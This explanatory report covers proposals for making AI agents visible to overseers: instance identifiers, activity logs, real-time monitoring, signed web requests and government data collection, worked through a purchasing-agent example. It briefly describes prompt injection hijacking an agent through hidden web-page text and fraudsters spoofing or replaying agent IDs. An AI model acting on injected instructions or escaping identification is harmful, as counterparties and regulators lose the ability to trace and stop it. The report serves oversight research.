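# Making AI agents visible to overseers: identifiers, activity records and their costs

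## What visibility into AI agents means and why it was proposed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting through tools or services, with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which answers its user, an agent may send emails, book flights or place orders, so it interacts with people who never chose to use it. Since 2023, a fairly small group of researchers has proposed that agents carry identifiers and leave records, so that those people, and the authorities they complain to, can find out which agent did what and for whom.

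Suppose a small furniture workshop hands its purchasing to an AI agent. The owner instructs it to keep timber, screws and varnish in stock within a monthly budget, and the agent compares prices on suppliers' websites, fills in the order forms and pays. One day a varnish supplier receives forty orders from the agent within an hour and ships half of them before anyone notices. The supplier has an account name and an internet address, which may lead to the workshop if the account is genuine. They do not show whether a person or a program placed the orders, which program it was, which company runs it, or whether it is flooding other suppliers at the same time. A regulator who receives the supplier's complaint has even less information.

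An agent that orders through a supplier's website may not be recognized as one either. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which could order groceries by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser much as a person would. The EU's AI Act covers part of this gap by requiring that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. But as *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out, a person who knows that much may still not know which system it is. An investigator may not know whom to investigate, and it may be unclear whom to call to have a malfunctioning system shut down.

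### The parties

Who could supply the missing information depends on who stands where.

| Party | Role | In the workshop's case | What it sees by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Runs the underlying AI model and sells access to it | The company whose model the agent calls through an API (a programming interface) | Text going into and out of the model |
| Deployer | Operates the agent for its users | The software firm that sells the purchasing agent | The agent's inputs and outputs, including its orders |
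| User and principal | The user gives instructions; the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | The owner who types; the workshop as a business | Whatever the deployer's app displays |
| Tool provider | Maintains a service through which the agent acts | The payment company; the supplier, as owner of the ordering site | Requests to its own service |
| Counterparty | Deals with the agent | The varnish supplier | Its own side of the dealings |
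| Regulator | Enforces rules on the others | The authority that handles complaints about online trade | Complaints, and whatever firms have to report |

One company can hold several of these roles, and the literature does not use their names consistently. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant. OpenAI trained the model, so it is the "model developer". It also hosts the infrastructure connecting the model to tools, so it shares the role of "system deployer" with the firm that built the app. In the paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues list Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere as deployers, and leave cases where one deployer runs a system for another to later work.

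The workshop's agent is part of such a chain, so the omission matters. The practical argument for asking deployers to do the work is that an agent's inputs and outputs already pass through them. With two companies in the chain, the model provider handles the text but may never have heard of the workshop, while the software firm knows its customer but depends on someone else's model. There may also be no deployer, since a user can download a model and run an agent on rented or private hardware. Chan, in a summary also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, concedes that visibility is much harder to obtain in that case.

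### What the word covers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of visibility, which is information about "where, why, how, and by whom" people use AI agents. For the workshop, "where" is the suppliers' order pages and the payment service, and "why" is the standing instruction about stock. "How" includes the agent's tools and whether the owner approves each purchase. "By whom" is the workshop, though anyone investigating will also want the software firm's name.

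Visibility does not concern what goes on inside the model. Chan and colleagues use "explainability" for whether someone can understand why an AI system generated a particular output, such as why the agent preferred one brand of varnish to another. Visibility can be complete without explaining such choices, because a full list of forty orders does not show why the agent placed forty. Visibility differs much less from transparency. Chan and colleagues chose "visibility" only because they thought the term was somewhat more common among regulators, and their argument does not depend on the choice.

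"Visibility into AI Agents" restricts the term "visibility" to agents already in use, including those that a bank or a cloud company runs only for itself. The paper argues against relying on tests before release because much of what makes an agent risky comes later, when users fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), connect it to outside services, or wrap it in software that breaks a goal into steps and keeps calling the model until it has finished. Two agents built on the same underlying system can also behave differently because their instructions differ. A supplier dealing with an agent that has a payment card and a badly worded budget would therefore learn little about that agent from a test of the model.

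Kolt uses "visibility" more broadly, to cover both knowledge of what agents do and outsiders' access to the underlying models, such as auditors' access to code and training data. He considers agents black boxes because researchers cannot yet explain how large language models work and because the companies that build them disclose little. Identifiers and activity records do nothing about the first problem and only a little about the second, so the narrower definition from Chan and colleagues better fits the proposals that follow.

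The paper proposes three measures. Agent identifiers show other parties whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, in more specific versions, which one. Real-time monitoring automatically checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that a deployer or tool provider can flag or block a harmful action. Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, so that people can investigate after something goes wrong or study effects that develop slowly.

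### Five risks and the information each calls for

Chan and colleagues base the case for visibility on five risks that arise when a person no longer guides each step. A person doing so may notice trouble, and their competence limits what the system can do. Without that person, an agent can take a string of consequential actions before anyone looks, with skills its user may lack. Chan and colleagues wrote in early 2024, when agents often failed at simple tasks, but argued from investment and scaling trends that nobody should count on this lasting. Their list is therefore a forecast, illustrated with older episodes from finance and social media instead of cases involving AI agents.

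**Malicious use.** AI systems had already helped with voice-cloning scams and fake news. The worry is that agents could carry out the whole job for people who lack the training to do it themselves, including the design of biological or chemical weapons if agents ever match human scientists. Regulators would need to know how people use agents, which outside systems those agents interact with and, after a harm, who the user was. If a fraudster used a hundred purchasing agents to buy from suppliers with stolen card numbers, and nothing linked the agents to their user, regulators could trace the purchases only to the card owners, who are victims themselves.

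**Overreliance and disempowerment.** Firms may hand agents high-stakes work because human alternatives become slower and more expensive. A malfunction may then go unnoticed because no one has the expertise to spot it, and the user may be unable to bear the losses from switching the agent off. Chan, in his summary, compares this with banks that governments consider too big to fail. According to the 2024 paper, societies need, at minimum, information about the extent of reliance and whether it is justified. A count of agents in accounting departments would show the extent, but whether firms are right to rely on them is far harder to judge, because that requires knowing how often the agents err and how often the people they replaced did.

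**Delayed and diffuse impacts.** An impact is diffuse, roughly, when it is hard to see except in aggregate. The paper's example is an agent that screens and interviews applicants, decides whom to hire and then assesses the people it hired. A bias in such an agent could become entrenched before anyone compared results across companies. The paper also suggests that agents could subtly favour their developers, as large platforms sometimes favour their own products. In purchasing, for example, each of the workshop's orders might look sensible, and a tilt towards suppliers with some tie to the developer would show only in a year of orders from thousands of firms. This risk calls for long-term tracking of how much agents are used, and in what ways, across many areas of application.

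Some risks arise from groups of agents. Automated trading algorithms reacted to one another in the flash crash of 2010, and AI agents could fall into similar feedback loops. Agents that share a component, such as one underlying model, may also fail in the same way at the same time. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a loan-approval chatbot that fails 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle the failures. If it fails for everyone on the same day, lending stops. Records of a single agent will not show such patterns, so an overseer would need information about how groups of agents interact and which agents share components.

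An agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a task. If the workshop's agent starts one subagent per supplier, each can malfunction or be compromised by an attacker, and stopping the forty orders means finding every subagent. Chan and colleagues noted that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a subagent. As a first step, they asked for information about how often agents do this and how the subagents operate.

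The five risks require different information. Investigating malicious use requires information that identifies a person. Overreliance and diffuse effects mostly require counts and trends, where names add little and put people's privacy at risk. A system designed to catch the fraudster would collect the wrong information for the hiring example, and probably too much about the workshop.

### How the proposals developed

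The OpenAI white paper by Shavit and colleagues addresses who is accountable when an AI agent causes harm. In its example, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have made the purchases themselves, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Since each party could blame another, the paper proposes that at least one human or legal entity be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Its seven practices include a ledger of the agent's actions, which the deployer would show to the user, and a unique identifier for each agent instance (one running copy with its own user and history), similar to a business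 registration. OpenAI announced a programme of research grants of $10,000 to $100,000 alongside the paper.

In January 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* treated these suggestions as a subject in their own right. It widened the audience for the information from users to regulators, service providers and the public, and compared versions of each measure by how much they reveal and how intrusive they are. In June 2024, *IDs for AI Systems* covered only identifiers. It drew on the example of aircraft tail numbers, which can be used to look up a particular aeroplane's maintenance and incident history as well as facts about its type.

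Kolt, a law professor and a co-author of both 2024 papers, draws on economic theory about what happens when one party acts for another and knows more than the party it acts for. The standard remedies are incentives, monitoring and penalties, and Kolt doubts that any of them transfers easily to AI agents. It is not clear how fines or prison would deter software, and human supervision close enough to catch every error would defeat the purpose of delegating. Visibility is one of three principles he proposes instead, along with liability and "inclusivity", by which he means that agents should serve more interests than those of a single user. He thinks agents are easier to oversee than employees in one respect, because developers can design them to produce detailed records of their own activity automatically.

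*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) then made identification part of a larger programme, which it compared with traffic safety, where society trains drivers and also builds roundabouts and traffic lights. The programme's three functions are to attribute actions and other information to agents, users or other parties, to shape how agents interact with others, and to detect and undo harm, for instance by reversing an agent's transactions.

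The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Alan Chan is first author of three of them, and Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung co-authored all three. Kolt co-authored two of those three, so only the OpenAI paper comes from a separate team, and OpenAI is a model provider with a stake in who is held accountable.

These researchers also qualify their proposals. Shavit and colleagues say they do not yet have strong recommendations on how to structure accountability. They would keep identification optional and allow anonymity in many circumstances, but let a bank or tool provider demand identification before a high-stakes dealing. In the 2024 visibility paper, Chan and colleagues decline to advocate immediate implementation and ask for more research into the measures and their harms. The paper on IDs recommends "limited experimentation", in which a service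 that handles financial transactions might slow down agents that present no ID but should still let them in. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues take no position on which infrastructure should come first, though they observe that IDs are useful only once other parties recognise them, whereas a way to reverse an agent's mistakes is useful immediately. Kolt goes furthest, calling adequate visibility a priority for developers and regulators, but he grants that monitoring only identifies problems and does not by itself prevent or penalise them. Chan and colleagues similarly concede in the visibility paper that people harmed by agents may understand what happened and still lack the power to do anything about it.

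## The evidence regulators lack about agent use

Regulators are often in the opposite position. They have powers over the companies involved but know little about what agents do once people start using them. Some researchers draw a conclusion from this about the order in which laws should come. Their argument has four steps:

1. Good rules depend on facts about how people use agents and what harm follows.
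2. Those facts come into being only after deployment.
3. Private companies hold them.
4. So a duty to disclose has to come before rules that restrict what agents may do.

Step one is hard to dispute. Requiring the workshop's owner to confirm every order above £500 does some good if purchasing agents often make mistakes and owners read what they confirm, but otherwise it only adds a click. Step two is the visibility paper's case against relying on pre-release tests. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) makes the same case for language-based AI systems in general.

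The argument depends mostly on step three. Besides the claim about who has the data, this step requires that outsiders cannot get the facts another way and that companies will not volunteer enough of them. If regulators could look the facts up or get them by asking, nobody would need a legal duty.

Stein and colleagues sort information about agent use by who has it. Companies that host models know which businesses and industries send them requests, and companies that build applications know what their users do. Evidence of harm is scattered among incident reports, surveys and the people affected. Customers expect confidentiality from both kinds of company, which gives the companies a legitimate reason not to share what they know.

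### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. The agents were selected from 95 candidates. All were general-purpose products that anyone could obtain, and each met at least one test of importance, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser, and thirteen were platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

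For each agent, the team tried to fill in 45 fields, from the legal entity responsible to the means of stopping the agent. They used only public material and did not test the agents. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The team then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Under a quarter replied, and only four of the thirty sent substantive comments.

The team found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or about 17%, but the gaps were concentrated in the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 were empty. Business platforms, the type closest to the workshop's agent, had the largest share of those fields blank, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. The team found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was the only one with information in all eight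 safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

A blank field may mean that a company did no safety testing or that it did not publish the results, so the figures show a lack of disclosure but cannot show carelessness. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. The first conclusion is well supported, at least for safety information, since most companies did not fill the gaps even when the team wrote to them. Two members of the team, Noam Kolt and Kevin Wei, had co-written the 2024 visibility paper and so came to the project with a view, but readers can check the entries because the team archived its web sources.

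The Index describes products, so it bears less directly on use. A regulator reading a complete entry for a purchasing agent would learn which tools the agent has and when it asks for approval, but not how many firms run it or how often it orders the wrong item.

### What providers publish about use

Information of that kind becomes public when a provider chooses to release it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests by the model to use an outside tool) from businesses that build on Anthropic's model, Claude, through its API. It also draws on data from Claude Code, including about 500,000 sessions analysed in parts of the study.

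To protect customers, Anthropic had Claude read each sampled call together with the conversation around it, score the call's risk and autonomy each from 1 to 10, and judge whether a human seemed to be involved. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and published averages only for clusters with enough calls and customers.

The results are mostly reassuring. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Nearly half of all calls concerned software engineering. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1% of stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

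Anthropic acknowledges that it had no reliable way to link separate API calls into one agent's session. It could not tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place, and it suspected that many of the riskiest actions were security tests. Claude also tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. For privacy reasons, staff could not read the underlying customer data to correct such errors.

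Anthropic published the instructions it gave Claude for classifying the calls, so critics can examine them, but only Anthropic has the traffic needed to run the classification. Outsiders also cannot find out what the omitted clusters contained, and a regulator worried about malicious use would want to know about those rare cases in particular. The study also covers only one provider. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people again relied on the company's own privacy-preserving analysis of its own product.

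This matters most when the findings are used to give advice. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users, and they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic infers that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and it advises governments against requiring human approval of every action. That advice may well be right, and it would count against the £500 rule. But such a rule would bind Anthropic, and a government that doubted the advice could not rerun the analysis. The data existed only because Anthropic chose to build the means of collecting them, and other providers can choose not to.

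### What a government can find out for itself

In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, also first author of the 2024 paper on monitoring, tested how much a government can learn about agent use without the providers by studying the tools that agents connect to. Many developers publish such tools openly in small programs called servers, which follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers published between November 2024 and February 2026, classified them with a language model, and used download counts as a rough guide to popularity. Tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analysing it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

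The Bank of England collaborated on the project, which used payments as its test case. The number of servers that let an agent make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This roughly kept pace with public tools of all kinds, which grew about 36-fold over the same months. The count does not measure how many payments agents made. Downloads show that someone installed a tool, but not whether an agent ever called it, and Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers in the full dataset. The data also exclude private tools.

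The method may also become less useful over time. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. If the workshop's agent orders varnish through a browser, Stein would see at most one more download of a browser tool. He expects tool counts to become less informative about particular sectors if this trend continues, and useless if agents start writing their own tools.

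For finance, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or hours, and how correlated their behavior is. These measures require aggregate data, and at present no single party could work out even the share. Suppose varnish suppliers take 10,000 orders in a month and agents place 2,000 of them, using models from three providers. The share is 20%, but each provider sees only its own agents' attempted orders and doesn't know the total. The payment company knows the total but cannot tell which orders came from agents. To calculate the share, someone has to add up the providers' reports, or payments need a mark showing that an agent made them.

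The 2024 paper by Stein and colleagues lists data points that governments could start with.

| Data point | Who would usually supply it | What it could reveal | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by industry | Companies hosting models | Over-reliance or market concentration in critical sectors | Shows competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Use by region | Companies hosting models | How adoption relates to local economic outcomes | The same |
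| Hours when a model was unavailable | Companies hosting models | Harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already pushes companies to keep this low |
| Purpose of requests, such as screening CVs | Application developers | Which uses deserve attention first | Shows competitors where the gaps in the market are |

None of these requires a user's name. Governments could ask companies to share the information voluntarily, as payment companies already do when they give aggregated figures to the UK's Office for National Statistics. But Stein and colleagues warn that the companies on the best terms with government may supply the most, which would skew the picture. Governments could instead make disclosure compulsory, and the paper cites a 2017 British law that lets the same office require businesses to answer its surveys.

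### Does evidence have to come first?

People who want strict rules soon may see the four steps as an excuse for delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, show why that suspicion is reasonable. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests spent decades insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify action, and Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern in recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, opposes any new regulatory regime until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. An article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argues more mildly that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard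 of evidence. Casper and colleagues note that five of the seventeen had industry ties the article did not originally mention.

They respond by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what companies may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how companies go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Limited evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces evidence. Their fifteen proposed goals include registers of advanced models, incident reports and regular reports on how people use deployed systems. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a requirement for regular reports on use.

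This supports a weaker version of step four, in which "before" does not mean that legislatures must wait for the data to restrict agents. Disclosure duties need less proof than restrictions, so a legislature can pass them now and still restrict agents on other grounds in the meantime. It may have to, since some harms don't show up in usage data until they happen. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Similarly, a year of data showing no problems with purchasing agents would not rule out a serious failure later.

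Critics also say that such duties burden companies and make heavier regulation easier to introduce. Casper and colleagues reply to the second objection that disclosure leads to restrictions only if the facts persuade lawmakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from facts. Their reply on burden is less convincing for agents. They call the cost of a registration rule practically negligible, but they are referring to the few companies whose models pass a high threshold of cost or computing power, and they note that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work. The software firm behind the workshop's agent has made no such promise and may have a staff of ten. Detailed records of what its agents do would also expose its customers, whom the rule does not aim to regulate. The case for process regulation is therefore much stronger for requiring totals from large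 providers than for requiring detailed records from every deployer.

### Data that nobody uses

Disclosure may also have no effect. Many American state and local governments now ask AI vendors to complete the AI FactSheet, a standard form designed by the GovAI Coalition. According to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), researchers have hardly examined how vendors complete the form or whether it helps officials assess what they are buying. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the EU's AI Act, under which providers can generally meet their duty to update risk assessments through periodic reports. Agents change with their tasks and surroundings, so such a report may be out of date when it arrives. Better drafting alone would not fix this, because regulators also need staff, money and technical systems to follow agents continuously.

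Stein and colleagues accept much of this. In all their examples of monitoring that works, the findings can lead to action. The US Food and Drug Administration links doctors' observations to data on whole populations, and it can then add a warning to a drug or withdraw it. Investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, which fits the idea that data help only when a capable institution can act on them. Stein and colleagues therefore advise governments to begin with a few data points, analyse them, and use the results to decide what to request next. Stein's count of payment tools could serve as a first round, since it takes few resources and could help the Bank of England decide which companies to question.

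Casper and colleagues have another reply, which does not depend on regulators reading the documents. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later find the document. If the law required companies to write it, and let courts compare it with what competitors had written, companies would have reason to take more care. But this depends on someone suing. A slight bias towards certain suppliers would not cost any single workshop enough to justify a lawsuit, and the figures would matter only if an agency had staff to examine them.

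## Identifiers for individual agent instances

A varnish supplier that receives forty orders from an AI agent needs a way to contact whoever runs the agent and to recognise the agent if it returns the next day. The agent therefore has to carry an identifier, and someone has to decide what the identifier refers to. Totals like those a statistics office collects can be compiled without identifying individual agents.

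An identifier could refer to a model or to a product built on it. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, uses a narrower unit, the instance, defined by a user and a history of interaction. One chat session with ChatGPT is an instance, and so is the workshop's purchasing agent, with its owner's instructions and its own history of orders. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper on infrastructure compares instances to processes on a computer. Someone who opens the same program twice has two processes, each with its own number, and can close one without affecting the other.

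Instances of the same system can behave differently even when they were given the same instructions. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads (prompt injection) and take over that session while thousands of others run normally. An instance can also malfunction. What happens in one instance has no effect on another unless they exchange messages or act on the same thing, such as a bank account.

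The supplier can therefore use the identifier to find the cause. If all forty orders carry the same instance identifier, one agent is probably stuck in a loop, and stopping it ends the trouble. If they carry forty different identifiers from the same product, that suggests a fault in the product, and the software firm should stop every copy.

### What existing identifiers miss

The supplier already receives several pieces of identifying information, and some of them work well for other purposes.

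| Existing means | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| API token (a secret string that lets a program use a service) | The user or device that holds the token | The same agent at another service, or one among several agents that share the token |
| User account | The customer | Which of the customer's agents acted, or whether the customer acted in person |
| IP address | The network connection at that moment | Any agent reliably, since addresses change and several users may share one |
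| Watermark (a hidden signal in generated content) | That an AI system made a text or image | The particular instance, unless the watermark contains an ID |
| System card (a developer's document on a system's tests and limits) | Nothing by itself; it describes a system | Any instance |

Software can also put the AI system's name into its requests, but an attacker can copy the name.

The supplier can block the workshop's account without an ID. An ID would help more in a similar case that Chan and colleagues consider in their paper on IDs, in which an agent malfunctions across many services at once. Each service can revoke its own token, but the agent carries on elsewhere, and no service can tell that the others are having trouble with the same agent. If they all received the same identifier, they could report it to the deployer, who would see several complaints about one instance and could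 shut it down. The user might notice the problem first, but a user with a dozen agents running in the background might not.

Chan and colleagues also consider an agent that starts subagents to make scam phone calls. They concede that IDs might only save time there, because police could instead trace the callers' IP addresses through internet providers. IDs seem to help most where an agent deals with many counterparties and each sees only a small part of what it does. This reasoning all rests on hypothetical cases, and nobody has yet measured how much faster investigations go when agents have IDs.

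### What an ID contains

The proposed identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the same system identifier, and each has its own instance identifier. The system identifier should change if the deployer changes the model behind its product, since ChatGPT running on GPT-4 is a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. The instance identifier can be random or encode useful information, such as the instance's start time.

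An ID consists of this string and the attributes that the deployer includes or links to. Chan and colleagues sort attributes into behaviour (such as past incidents), properties (such as test results), context (such as the agent's standing instructions and memory) and relationships to other instances. Attributes of the same kind can be more or less specific. An incident record might cover one instance, one user, every dealing between hospitals and a particular version of GPT-4, or all versions of GPT-4. For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggest including only a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the instances that started this one or that it started.

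In their 2024 visibility paper, Chan and colleagues describe a fuller identifier, which they call an agent card. It covers the underlying system, the particular instance (its tools, permissions and goals, and whether a person or another agent started it) and the people and companies involved, including the user and the compute provider. A regulator who found an identifier on a fraudulent payment could look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

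The workshop's agent depends on two companies, a model provider and a software firm. An appendix to the paper on IDs deals briefly with such chains. The software firm should either link to the ID that the model provider issued or copy that ID's contents into its own. The example below, with invented values, shows what the firm's ID for the agent might contain.

| Field | Value | Applies to | Use to the varnish supplier |
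|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `stockbuyer-4.1:8c27e9` | This instance | Gives the supplier a string to quote in a complaint and to look for in later orders |
| Deployer | The software firm's name and an emergency contact | All the firm's agents | Tells the supplier whom to call to stop the agent |
| Underlying model | Provider, model version, link to the provider's ID | All instances of version 4.1 | Shows whether other troublesome agents share the model |
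| Started | 2 November 2026, 07:00 | This instance | Shows how long the agent has been running |
| System card | Link | All instances of version 4.1 | Lists test results and known weaknesses |
| Permissions | May order timber, screws and varnish | This instance | Makes an order for laptops suspicious |
| Human approval | Owner confirms orders above £500 | This instance | Shows that nobody checked the small orders |
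| Certificate | Auditor's name, what the auditor checked, expiry date | This instance | Adds an outside opinion |
| Incidents | Link to a database | All instances of version 4.1 | Shows whether repeated orders are a known fault |
| Started by | The user | This instance | Shows that no other agent is behind this one |
| Signature | A code computed with the firm's secret key | This ID | Lets the supplier check that the firm issued the ID |

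The identifier omits the workshop's name, which the supplier already has from the delivery address. Chan and colleagues think a user identifier may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure. The approval field is useful to an investigator, but a supplier who knows about the £500 limit has a reason to price an order at £495. The firm would do better to show that field to auditors and hide it from sellers, a kind of selective disclosure that Chan and colleagues allow for.

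### Where the ID appears and when it changes

How an agent presents its ID depends on what it is producing. For a request to another program, the visibility paper suggests putting the ID in a header, a line of information that software sends with a request and people do not normally see. An image would need a watermark. A user could see the ID by pointing at an icon in the chat window.

An agent does not need to attach an ID to everything it does. Chan and colleagues would attach IDs to significant outputs, such as purchases, and to outputs above some threshold, such as requests for large amounts of computing power. Under that rule, the workshop's agent would attach its ID to orders and payments but could browse price lists without it. Services would also have to pass IDs on. For example, a bank that carries out an agent's payment should give the ID to the recipient.

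The paper on IDs also proposes rules for when a deployer should issue a new identifier. A user who clicks "new chat" gets a new instance with a new identifier. When a user reloads a saved session, the identifier should stay the same, because the session's earlier incidents and instructions still affect how the instance will behave. If the owner rejects the agent's proposed order, regenerates it and then continues from both versions, the two conversations can diverge, so each gets its own ID with a link to their common origin.

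Software can also combine several instances into one, for example by having two of them debate before it returns a result. The combined instance gets a new ID that links to its parts, since the parts may keep running separately. Fine-tuning can alter how every instance behaves, so it changes the system identifier, the part of the ID before the colon. The new system identifier should link to the old one. Chan and colleagues hesitate to include details of the training data, which customers may expect to stay private.

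These rules are harder to apply to the purchasing agent than to chat sessions. Suppose the software firm starts a new session every morning from the same instructions and a stored list of stock. Read literally, the rule for new instances gives the agent a new identifier each day, so a supplier who had trouble with it on Monday could not recognise it on Tuesday. If the firm treats the stored list as a saved state, the reloading rule applies and the agent keeps its identifier. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their simple definition of an instance leaves out memory, so deployers of long-running agents would have to decide for themselves which rule applies. Those with the most complaints would benefit most from a new identifier each day.

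Users can also evade the rules by copying an old conversation into a new session, which separates it from its earlier record. A deployer could look for such copies by comparing the inputs of a user's sessions, but that is intrusive, and Chan and colleagues would consider it only in high-stakes domains. Deployers cannot detect every combination of models either. If a user's own program calls one company's model and then another's, neither company can see the resulting agent.

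### Checking that an ID is genuine

An ID is only a piece of text, and a fraudster can type one. Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before the varnish supplier can rely on the ID it receives:

1. The ID that arrives is the same as the one its author created.
2. The party that claims to be the author really is the author.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that presents it.
4. The supplier trusts the author.

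Tampering breaks condition 1. For example, someone might intercept the ID in transit and delete a link to past incidents. Encrypted transport (TLS, used by "https" addresses) prevents this between the two ends of a connection. But if the order passes through an online marketplace, the encryption ends there, and the marketplace could alter the ID before forwarding it.

In ID spoofing, which breaks condition 2, a fraudster writes an ID and claims that the software firm issued it. A digital signature guards against this. The firm keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. It uses the secret key to compute a code from the text of the ID, and anyone can use the public key to check that the code fits the text. Changing a single character makes the check fail, so a signature also exposes tampering by the marketplace. The supplier still has to know that the public key is the firm's, so Chan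 and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party might vouch for it, as certificate authorities do for websites.

A signature of that kind does not prevent instance spoofing, in which the fraudster copies the workshop agent's genuine ID, signature included, and attaches it to his own agent's orders. To prevent this, the firm has to bind the ID to the output, for example by signing the order and the ID together, so that the copied ID is not valid for any other order. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, an existing standard that binds claims about origin to images and other content. Even with binding, the fraudster could send the same signed order forty times. A time limit helps, and so does a serial number that the supplier accepts only once.

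No comparable technique exists for condition 4, and Chan and colleagues leave it aside, along with the question of whether the attributes are accurate. A firm can put a valid signature on a false claim. Outside certification is the usual remedy, but the infrastructure paper describes a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did so without checking them, and a 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. Less scrupulous sites presumably had more reason to seek certification.

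Even an accurate ID from an honest firm can accompany a hijacked agent. If hidden text on a web page takes over the workshop's purchasing agent, its orders still go out under its own correctly signed ID, and all four conditions hold. In one scenario from the paper on IDs, a trusted third party reads the agent's history while it runs, looks for injected instructions and adds a certificate if it finds none. That party would see everything the agent has done. Testing the agent's behaviour and attaching the results would expose less, but the tests might miss a hijack that shows only in certain situations.

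### Signed web requests

Websites can already check some of this. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for signing messages in HTTP, the protocol browsers and other programs use to request web pages. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth has been adapting it to bots and AI agents.

An agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website. When the agent requests a page, its software signs a few facts about the request, including the domain it is visiting and the period in which the signature is valid. It sends the signature and a pointer to the published key in the request's headers. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. Someone who copies the headers cannot use them at a different website, because the domain would not match,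 or at the same one after the signature expires. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, and Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, checks such signatures for its customers.

This signing scheme addresses ID spoofing at the operator level and limits how long a copied signature is useful, but it does not identify an instance. If the software firm signs for all its customers with one key, the varnish supplier can tell that the forty orders came from the firm's agents, but not that a single agent placed them all. The signature also does not have to cover the body of the request, which contains the order, so the supplier may be able to verify who visited the site but not what they ordered.

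The scheme provides no attributes either, and a valid signature shows control of a domain name, which a fraudster can also buy. It doesn't cover phone calls or emails. The HTTP standard lets a sender choose which headers to sign, so the firm could easily close part of the gap by putting `stockbuyer-4.1:8c27e9` in a header and signing it with the rest. For the supplier's software to interpret that header, websites and agent operators would have to agree on a format.

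### Domain names and official schemes

Several companies want to build such an agreement on the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns website names into network addresses. The Agent Name Service, which came out of the domain registrar GoDaddy, gives an agent a name under a domain that its operator already owns. The name includes a version number and is backed by digital certificates. GoDaddy also runs a registry that ties agents to domain names and keeps a permanent log of when each registration began, was renewed or ended. It confirms the organisation behind an agent only if the agent has "extended verification". DNS-AID, a draft standard that the security firm Infoblox is promoting, lets operators publish the information that others need to find an agent and connect to it.

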